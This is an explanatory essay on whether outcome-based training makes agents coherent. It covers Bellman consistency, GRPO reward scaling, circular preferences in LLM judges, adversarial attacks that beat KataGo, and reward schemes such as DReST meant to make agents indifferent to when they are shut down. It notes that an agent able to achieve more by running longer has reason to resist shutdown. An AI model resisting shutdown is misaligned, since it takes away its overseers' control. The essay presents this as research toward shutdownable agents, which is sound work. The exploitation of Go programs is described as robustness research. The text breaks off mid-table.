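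Whether the trader counts as incoherent also depends on what its preferences are about. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any fixed rule for choosing actions from states is optimal for some reward, such as +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it. A trader that accepts every swap, for example, maximizes the number of swaps it accepts. Its preferences are circular only if they are about which good it ends up with.

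### Consistency between successive values

An agent that plans ahead needs to estimate each situation's value, which is the return it can still earn from there. Suppose the toy trader holds B and the offer of A is coming. It can keep B for a return of 12, or pay 1 for A, which is worth 14, for a return of 13. The value is the larger return, 13. If the trader holds C with both offers to come, it can keep C for 10 or pay 1 for B and reach the situation worth 13, so the value is 12, which matches the best return in training.

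The general rule is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + V(s′)]

The value V of a situation s equals the reward r for the best available action a plus the value of the situation s′ that follows. If chance affects what follows, the equation uses the average value. An agent with inconsistent values can lose reward. For example, if the toy trader valued B at 9 with the offer of A still to come, it would refuse the first swap and earn 10 instead of 12.

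John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, treats the Bellman equation as a test of coherence in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). He compares it to checking a stored table of Fibonacci numbers, in which each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighboring entries are 3, 5 and 11, you can tell that at least one of them is wrong without seeing the rest of the table. The Bellman equation allows similar local checks. These checks take the same form whatever the final outcomes are worth, so a system that fails them isn't maximizing any utility function over final outcomes.

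No value function fits the toy trader with p = 1. If only one offer remains and the trader accepts whichever one comes, B must be worth at least 1 more than C, A at least 1 more than B, and C at least 1 more than A. Together, these requirements would make each good worth at least 3 more than itself. Without the fee, the trader could value all three goods equally and accept every offer without contradiction. Wentworth sets aside value functions that rate everything equally, calling them trivial.

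The test applies only to preferences about final outcomes. As Wentworth notes, any set of values fits some utility function that also rewards individual steps. A commenter objected that the post seemed to allow for few possibilities between an agent that pursues a distant goal and something like a rock, and gave the counterexample of a person who wants to get out of debt but also wants to act honorably at every step.

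Training enforces the Bellman equation only in part. To earn the best possible return, a policy has to choose well only in the situations it reaches from the training starts. In the first run, the trader never holds A while someone offers it C, so its choice there can violate the equation without lowering its return. Some methods train a separate network to estimate values, but they too adjust the estimates using situations that training visits. The network's design determines its estimates elsewhere.

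Combining two coherent rewards can also make an agent's choices inconsistent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. Always working has a total value of 3.00, and playing today then working ever after has a value of 3.20, so the agent plays today. It faces the same comparison every day, so it always plays, which has a total value of only 1.00. The values of work and play each satisfy the Bellman equation, but their sum doesn't unless the agent keeps track of how long it has been playing.

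### Dividing by the spread of rewards

The gradient of −5e assumes that the trainer uses returns on their original scale. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, changes the scale. The trainer samples a group of attempts at one task, or prompt, and weights each attempt by

(R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The purpose of the division, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to make updates comparable across prompts with different ranges of reward. Suppose one attempt in four passes:

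| Reward for passing | Group mean | Standard deviation | Weight of the pass | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 100 | 25 | 43.3 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The weights are identical, except for the effect of a tiny constant that trainers add to the denominator in practice to avoid dividing by zero. A developer might set a reward of 100 for closing a security hole and 1 for tidying a comment, but the model would get the same training as if both rewards were 1.

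The same thing happens to the toy trader. If four attempts start with A and one of them refuses the swap, the returns are 14, 9, 9 and 9, and the weights are again 1.73 and −0.58. If the payment for C rises to 14.9, the swap loses 0.1 instead of 5, but the weights stay the same. With large groups, the gradient on z changes from −5e·p(1 − p) to −e·√(p(1 − p)). The pressure against the swap still depends on how often it comes up in training, but no longer on how much it loses. If the returns also vary for other reasons, the size of the loss matters, but only relative to that variation.

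The division can therefore magnify trivial differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, that end up with similar weights. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, the weights depend only on which one scored higher.

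Because the tasks share weights, a change to the network can improve one and harm another, so the result of training depends on how much each task counts. Suppose the model succeeds half the time at both the security task and the tidying task, and a change would raise its success rate on security by 1 percentage point and lower its success rate on tidying by 10. With rewards of 100 for security and 1 for tidying, the change gains 1 and loses 0.1, so training on the original scale pushes toward it. GRPO pushes against it because it gives the two tasks equal weight.

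Bay and Yearick build on an earlier result that, for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, GRPO maximizes the sum over prompts of 2·arcsin(√s), where s is the success rate on that prompt. This sum still ranks policies completely and transitively, but it isn't an expected reward. For example, a model that solves one problem 90 percent of the time and never solves another gets 2.50, while a model that solves each 40 percent of the time gets 2.74, even though the second model solves fewer problems on average.

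This matters for coherence because of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In Pitis's version, suppose that several objectives and their combination all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the combination ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. Then the combined value must be a weighted sum with fixed weights. GRPO instead weights each prompt by 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the model's success rate on that prompt. This weight is about 10 when the model succeeds 1 percent of the time and falls to 2 when it succeeds half the time, so the relative weight of two tasks changes as the model gets better at one of them.

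Current methods differ on whether to divide. *ReMaRL* (2026), which leaves a language model unchanged and trains only a policy for which words to fill in and which to mask again, still divides. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which trains agents to plan tasks on mobile phones, also divides, but once an agent succeeds reliably it sets a minimum for the denominator so that small differences in efficiency don't count for too much. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes the components of the reward separately before combining them.

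The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the division in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and only subtracted the group mean. Song and colleagues also trained their software-repair agent on the differences without rescaling them. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left out the division when training forecasters because it can distort the probabilities the forecasters report. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found that models improved faster without it.

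Removing the division doesn't always help. In *GDPO*'s tests, a small model produced correctly formatted tool calls 76 percent of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, and never when trained without the division. Removing the division makes less difference when every reward is 0 or 1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) calculates that in groups of up to 16, any group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so dividing changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about two at most.

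Developers can also set the balance between tasks without using the reward. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them, and chose how much weight to give each one.

Even without the division, a reward of 100 for one task and 1 for another doesn't directly teach an agent which to choose. The trainer compares attempts at the same task, and the larger reward only gives those comparisons more weight. Training that choice directly requires an episode that offers both tasks but leaves time for only one. Returns of 100 and 1 can then appear in the same group, and the better choice gets the larger weight whether or not the trainer divides.

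## Graders whose own judgments are circular

The toy trader's payments and the coding agent's tests give each attempt a number directly. Essays and summaries can't be checked with a test suite, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, pick the better of two answers. The judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function fits such a cycle, but the trainer still has to turn it into rewards.

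### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge answers to the instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They took answers from three models at a time, showed the judge each pair in both orders, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, depending on the trio, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9 to 22.9 percent. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive most often when the three models were about equally good. When the researchers averaged its verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared.

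*ELSPR* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 67.96 percent for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but it measures something else. It is the share of answers, out of seven to each question, that belong to some loop of preferences. If a verdict flips when the answers swap places, the pair counts as a tie, and a tie can close a loop. (*TrustJudge* (2025) also traces non-transitivity to ambiguous ties, and reduces it by using the judge's probabilities instead of its bare verdicts.)

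On this measure, a single mistake can count against every answer. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. All seven then lie on one loop, which gives a score of 100 percent. To count cyclic triples instead, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula:

cyclic triples = C(n, 3) − Σᵢ C(sᵢ, 2)

Here C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three answers from n, and sᵢ is the number of answers that answer i beats. The seven answers beat 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 others, so 35 − (10 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1) = 5 of the 35 triples are circular, or 14 percent.

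The same gap appears in real data. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On average, 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples of summaries were cyclic, but 33 to 67 percent of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. On one document, 30 percent of one judge's triples were cyclic.

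For newer judges, the order of the options is a bigger problem than cycles. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and two other models on summaries of 200 science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, they changed their pick on 24 to 53 percent of pairs if the summaries swapped places. They usually favored whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Among the triples where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs (between 117 and 365 of 800), at most 1.7 percent were cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found higher rates of non-transitivity: 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

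A judge can produce few cycles and still be unreliable. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, a judge that made up a new random ranking on every run would never produce a cycle within a run. They had three models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The Llama model had the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most consistent from one run to the next.

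A trainer could average away cycles if they were random errors around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models by asking them repeatedly about every pair in sets of 50 items, such as jokes. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of this rule were too large for noise to explain. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

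A mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did. When it did, the model resembled the company board in Bales's example, where each member has transitive preferences but the majority votes form a cycle. But one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks.

### A cycle with 60 percent odds

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60 percent of the time. A mixture of rankings can produce these preferences. For example, the judge could toss a coin 40 percent of the time and otherwise follow one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, chosen at random. Two of the three rankings put A above B, so A beats B with probability 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6.

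A grader might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60 percent of the time. If a trainer gives each answer one fixed score, fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, all three get the same score. They then earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model toward any of them.

Or the trainer could reward each answer by how often it beats the answers the model currently gives. If the model gives A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, and two identical answers each count as half a win, the rewards are:

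| Answer | Against A (80%) | Against B (10%) | Against C (10%) | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

Training now makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B has the highest win rate, and once B is common enough, A does.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze this kind of feedback in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that trains directly on comparisons. In each round, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

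(its probability under a reference model) × exp(β × its win rate)

where β sets the size of the update. Suppose the trainer uses the latest model both as the reference and as the source of rival answers. With β = 10, the model's answers go round like this:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 4% | 7% | 89% |
| 13 | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| 18 | 85% | 15% | 0.1% |

By round 18 A leads again, but C has almost disappeared, so the swings are getting wider. Chen and colleagues proved that repeated training can oscillate indefinitely when preferences are cyclic, updates are large and the rival answers come mostly from the latest model. Training can settle if the updates are small enough and the reference stays tied to an earlier model.

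In any round, the win rates are three numbers, so they rank the answers without a cycle. The model in this example therefore never acquires a circular preference, although its favorite answer keeps changing.

### Forcing a ranking

The standard way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that A beats B to

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

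The trainer gives each outcome a single numeric score, fitted to the judge's verdicts, and uses the scores as rewards. The scores are transitive even if the verdicts are circular, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. An agent trained on the scores is therefore working toward a coherent objective, which the judge may not have.

The objective can depend on which pairs the judge compares. Suppose the pairs come from the model that gives A 80 percent of the time. The judge then compares A with B and A with C eight times each for every time it compares B with C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.28 for C, 0 for A and −0.28 for B. They imply that C beats B 64 percent of the time, although the judge prefers B. If the model had mostly given B, the same judge's comparisons would have given A the highest score.

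Xu and colleagues found that ranking models by their win rate against one fixed opponent gave different rankings for different opponents. Comparing every pair of models the same number of times avoids this problem. When they had every model face every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent.

### Removing cycles before training

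In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove cycles from a judge's verdicts during training. The judge compares every pair in a group of sampled answers. An algorithm then discards the fewest verdicts needed to eliminate the cycles, and each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus losses. The judges they measured, including GPT-5, produced a cycle in an average of 4.9 percent of groups of four answers, and in at most 6.7 percent.

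In one experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO and scored it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. The model scored 51.2 when rewarded on raw win rates, 51.6 when verdicts were discarded at random to break cycles, and 52.7 when only the smallest set of verdicts needed to break the cycles was discarded. Each figure is the best score from any point in two training runs, so some of the difference may be luck. Gupta and Kumar repaired rankings in a similar way, without training on them, and found that this did not consistently improve agreement with human rankings.

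Removing a cycle can also create a preference that wasn't in the verdicts. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer has one win and one loss, so all three net scores are zero. Discarding any one verdict breaks the cycle. Without the verdict for C over A, the rewards are +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, and without the verdict for A over B, they are +1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for A. The trainer then pushes the model toward an answer that scored highest only because of an arbitrary choice of which verdict to discard. If that choice varies from group to group, the pushes should roughly cancel out and leave noise.

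A judge that produces more cycles can also be more accurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave one judge four different prompts, and the more accurate prompts produced more cycles. With the most accurate prompt, the judge agreed with human choices 85.7 percent of the time and produced cycles in 6.7 percent of groups, compared with 76.8 percent and 2.3 percent with the least accurate. A trainer who chose a prompt for consistency alone would have picked the least accurate one, but that might not have been a mistake. With raw win rates as the reward, that prompt led to the best Arena-Hard score of the four, 51.4, against 51.0 for the most accurate.

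Another approach is to make the judge more consistent. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimate one ranking from noisy comparisons and train a model on the comparisons that ranking implies. This made the model more consistent without reducing its agreement with people. Judges often became less consistent when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. When GPT-3.5 compared summaries, reasoning first lowered the share of five-summary sets without a cycle from 82.5 to 63.3 percent.

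### Training toward an equilibrium

Other methods allow cyclic preferences and don't look for a single best answer. They treat training as a game in which two models each answer a prompt and the judge picks the winner. They aim for a Nash equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against any other policy. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that such a policy always exists, even when preferences are cyclic. For the 60 percent judge, this policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

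The equilibrium and Bradley-Terry approaches can lead to very different behavior. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 90 percent of the time, and still prefers B to C and C to A 60 percent of the time each. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks A first, C second and B last. But a model that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C 60 percent of the time. The equilibrium policy gives C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth each.

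An equilibrium is hard to reach because training on win rates tends to circle it. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated IPO and similar methods never settled in a game with three answers. The average of the policies produced during training can converge, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also notes of one such method, but using that average would mean running many language models at once. Methods that penalize departures from a reference model do settle, but the penalty changes the game, and the resulting policy may lose more than half the time to another policy. COMAL's algorithm solves the penalized game, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. This provably reaches the original game's equilibrium if each step is solved exactly.

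*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its model of a judge adds a cyclic term to the difference between two scores, so it can represent both a general ranking and the loops within it. Training relies mainly on the scores at first and gradually introduces the cyclic term.

An agent that maximizes one fixed score never needs to randomize, because it can always give a highest-scoring answer. The equilibrium policy has to randomize when preferences are cyclic, because any answer it always gave would lose to another.

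### When a model learns the cycle itself

A judge's circular preferences would pass to a model much more directly if training offered the model two answers at a time and rewarded it for picking the one the judge prefers, instead of letting it choose among all the answers it could write. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the model would earn the most reward by making the same choices. Developers create much the same situation when they train a new judge on an older judge's verdicts.

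In *ELSPR*'s second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on unfiltered comparisons had 64.28 percent of answers in loops. Filtering out non-transitive comparisons before fine-tuning reduced that to 50.50 percent. This fine-tuning trains the judge to imitate verdicts instead of rewarding outcomes, but a reward for matching the same verdicts would favor the same choices. Since about half the answers were still in loops after filtering, much of the new judge's inconsistency probably had a source other than the removed comparisons.

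## Go programs trained only to win, and how they are exploited

The rules of Go determine who won, so no judge is needed. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the only reward comes at the end, for winning or losing. Programs trained on that reward play far better than people. If pressure for results generally removed exploitable weaknesses, these programs should have few that a person could find.

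Researchers have tested this mostly on KataGo, the strongest Go program with publicly available code.

### How KataGo learns

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations. Each visit in this search follows one line of play to a new position and runs the network on it, so more visits usually mean stronger play.

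KataGo learns by self-play, playing both sides of its training games. Training adjusts its network so that its move probabilities match the results of its search and its predictions of who will win match the actual results (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). This differs from the policy-gradient update, but what counts as a good position still depends on how games turn out.

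Self-play also determines which positions KataGo trains on. KataGo loses a game through a mistake only if the copy it is playing exploits the mistake, and a copy that misevaluates the position in the same way may not. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, but actual training has no such guarantee.

KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move. According to Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap, which is a substantial head start between strong players.

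### An opponent that amateurs can beat

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. The researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

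When KataGo played without search, the first adversary could get it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, then trained a new adversary. It exploited a different weakness, using what is now known as the cyclic attack.

In a cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary encircles from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high many moves after the game is lost. The adversary then captures the whole ring.

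This adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72 percent at 10 million visits. Training it took about a tenth as much computation as training KataGo. Yet it plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned to carry out its attack without a computer's help, and the attack also worked against several other superhuman programs.

### Three defenses

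Players who know about the cyclic attack can easily teach a novice to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of teaching a superhuman program to do the same.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defense. From December 2022 they started 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended program, it won 92 percent of games. The extra training used 8 percent as much computation as the defense, and the adversary's strategy changed only slightly.

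They also found the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position, makes the recapture illegal, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under superko and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

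In February 2024 the developers added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the May 2024 network.

In each of the second defense's nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 percent of games against each adversary it trained on, but it rarely reached 100 percent.

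To check whether the protection carried over to unfamiliar opponents, the researchers trained a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It found its own version of the cyclic attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the defended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent. The last adversary from the contest itself did better against deep search:

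| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
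| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the contest | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The second defense also seems to have made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The full version of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) reports that after the nine rounds, the program lost 66 percent of its games against the 2022 version it started from, with both at 4,096 visits.

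The third defense changed the type of network. The known vulnerable Go programs probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, with no further training, still beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version of the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits.

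Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. Training against an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that both overlook. The researchers suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might uncover the cyclic attack and remove the weakness, but did not test this.

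In August 2026, after these experiments, KataGo's developers released a new transformer-based network. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says the network misreads complicated fights less often, but this claim is about ordinary games. The earlier transformer's defeats show that the design alone isn't a sufficient defense, but we can't infer from them how often an attacker trained against the new network would win.

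### Chess engines that disagree with themselves

Signs that a program evaluates positions badly include losing to an adversary and giving different values to positions that must be worth the same. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for such contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that also learned by self-play. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw.

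Some of the checks are closely related to the Bellman equation. Chess gives no reward until the game ends, so a position should be worth the same as the position after the best move. If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation. The other checks use symmetry. Swapping the two sides' pieces leaves the player to move with the same prospects, and so does rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling.

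The researchers ran the rotation and reflection check on 200,000 artificial positions and each of the other checks on 400,000 positions from real games. Leela examined 400 positions in its search for each evaluation. The table gives the share of cases in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
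|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were therefore rare, but some could decide a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

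Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to maximize the contradiction found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling did.

Leela was least consistent on the artificial positions, which are unlike those in most real games. One would expect this if training removes inconsistency mainly in familiar situations. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers applied seven rotations and reflections to each artificial position and counted the largest difference, which gave them more chances to find an inconsistency.

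Outcome training can't be the only source of these contradictions either. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, another superhuman engine, including a version that evaluates positions with rules written by human experts. It failed every type of check at least some of the time. Any engine that can't search to the end of the game has to estimate how good a position is, and its estimates for related positions may not agree.

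### Errors of judgment and circular preferences

None of these failures is a circular preference, because KataGo's training distinguishes only two outcomes, winning and losing, and a cycle of strict preferences needs at least three. When KataGo lets the adversary capture its ring of stones, it is probably misjudging which moves lead to a win, much as someone who prefers apples to pears may pick a box that turns out to contain pears.

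The results form a cycle among players, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues call this non-transitivity, and they stress it because it shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness and not by playing well. Such a cycle doesn't show that any player has cyclic preferences, since rock, paper and scissors form one even when both people playing simply want to win.

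Leela's contradictions are more like those of the forecaster who gave both rain and no rain a 60 percent chance. An engine that gives the player to move a 70 percent chance of winning in one position and a 10 percent chance in its mirror image is open to a Dutch book in the same way, even if its preferences are coherent. KataGo could lose as it did without even that much inconsistency, because estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

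So the Go results can't show whether outcome training removes circular preferences, but they do test an assumption behind the general argument, that enough pressure for results stops an agent from giving up things it could have had, even in unfamiliar situations. When KataGo ignores a move that would save its stones and win the game, it gives up the win, which is the only thing its training rewards. Yudkowsky allowed that very capable machines might keep some flaws, but only ones that humans couldn't spot, and even amateurs can spot this one.

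KataGo is limited evidence against the general argument because it is capable only at Go. A more general system might study its defeats between games or investigate why a weak-looking opponent keeps building the same shape, which KataGo can't do. But Tseng and colleagues emphasize that Go is a favorable case for the argument, because the game is adversarial by nature, the legal moves are few, and the programs' average play is far above the human level.

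The narrower answer, that training removes only what lowers reward in training, explains the original weakness well. Such rings seldom arise in self-play, so KataGo rarely lost a game by misjudging them, much as the toy trader never paid for a swap that the dealer didn't offer. The answer explains less well what happened once the developers added the attack to the training. When the attack appeared in only 0.08 percent of games, its rarity could explain why the network remained vulnerable. But in the nine-round defense, 18 percent of games were against an adversary, and a new version of the same attack still won. What the network learned from one version apparently didn't carry over well to the next, even though people see them as nearly the same problem. Training can therefore penalize one form of a mistake heavily and leave close variants in place.

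The results also count against Bales's second step, the claim that highly capable AI will not accept trades that guarantee it a loss, at least if that claim relies on capable systems being hard to exploit. Bales imagined an adversary searching an AI's code for inconsistencies, but Wang and colleagues only had to run KataGo's network and observe what it did.

Exploitability also makes preferences harder to measure. A coding agent that pays to switch from library to library until it returns to the first may have a circular preference, or it may always want the library that passes the most tests but overestimate each new one. It loses the same amount either way, but better information would stop the switching only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to offer choices whose consequences the agent already knows.

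## Reward functions that train agents to lack a preference

Researchers have deliberately trained agents to lack some preferences, using small mazes with visible coins. An agent in such a maze can learn exactly what each route earns, so its choices reflect its preferences rather than misjudgments. Training such agents would be impossible if rewarding outcomes inherently favored complete preferences.

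### No preference about when to stop

The preference in question is about when the agent is shut down. An agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Developers could try to make it indifferent between a shorter run and a longer one, but any small improvement to the longer run would then make the agent prefer it.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness instead. The agent would have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where length is the number of steps before shutdown. It would prefer more coins to fewer in runs of equal length, but would have no preference between runs of different lengths. Most people with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album would presumably choose one if enough money came with it, but this agent would still lack a preference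 however good the longer run became.

Thornley also infers preferences from choices, and counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random, even with uneven odds. Training an agent to lack a preference therefore means training it to choose randomly, and ordinary rewards can't require that. If an agent can always tell what state it is in, some policy that never randomizes earns the highest possible return. The agent may still choose randomly between options that tie, but this never earns more than a fixed choice would. Thornley's solution is to make the reward depend on the agent's own earlier choices, which it can't observe.

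### Discounting repeated lengths

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned this idea into a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same maze many times in a row. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

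λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. All other actions earn nothing.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent is shut down after two steps unless it presses a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a two-step run and a coin worth 4 in a three-step run. If the reward were the value of the coin, the agent would learn to press the button every time. Under DReST, c/m (the value collected divided by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length) is 2/2 = 1 for the short run and 4/4 = 1 for the long run, so the bigger coin has no advantage.

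Let λ be 0.9. The first run earns 1 whichever length the agent chooses. In the second run, repeating that length earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, and switching earns 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't tell one run from another. All it can do is press the button with the same probability p every time. Its expected return over two runs is then about

J = 1.95 + 0.21 · p(1 − p)

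which is highest when p is one half. The incentive is much stronger in a longer series. These are the returns over 32 runs if the agent always collects the best coin it can reach:

| How the agent chooses a length | Return |
|---|---|
| The same length every time | 15.9 |
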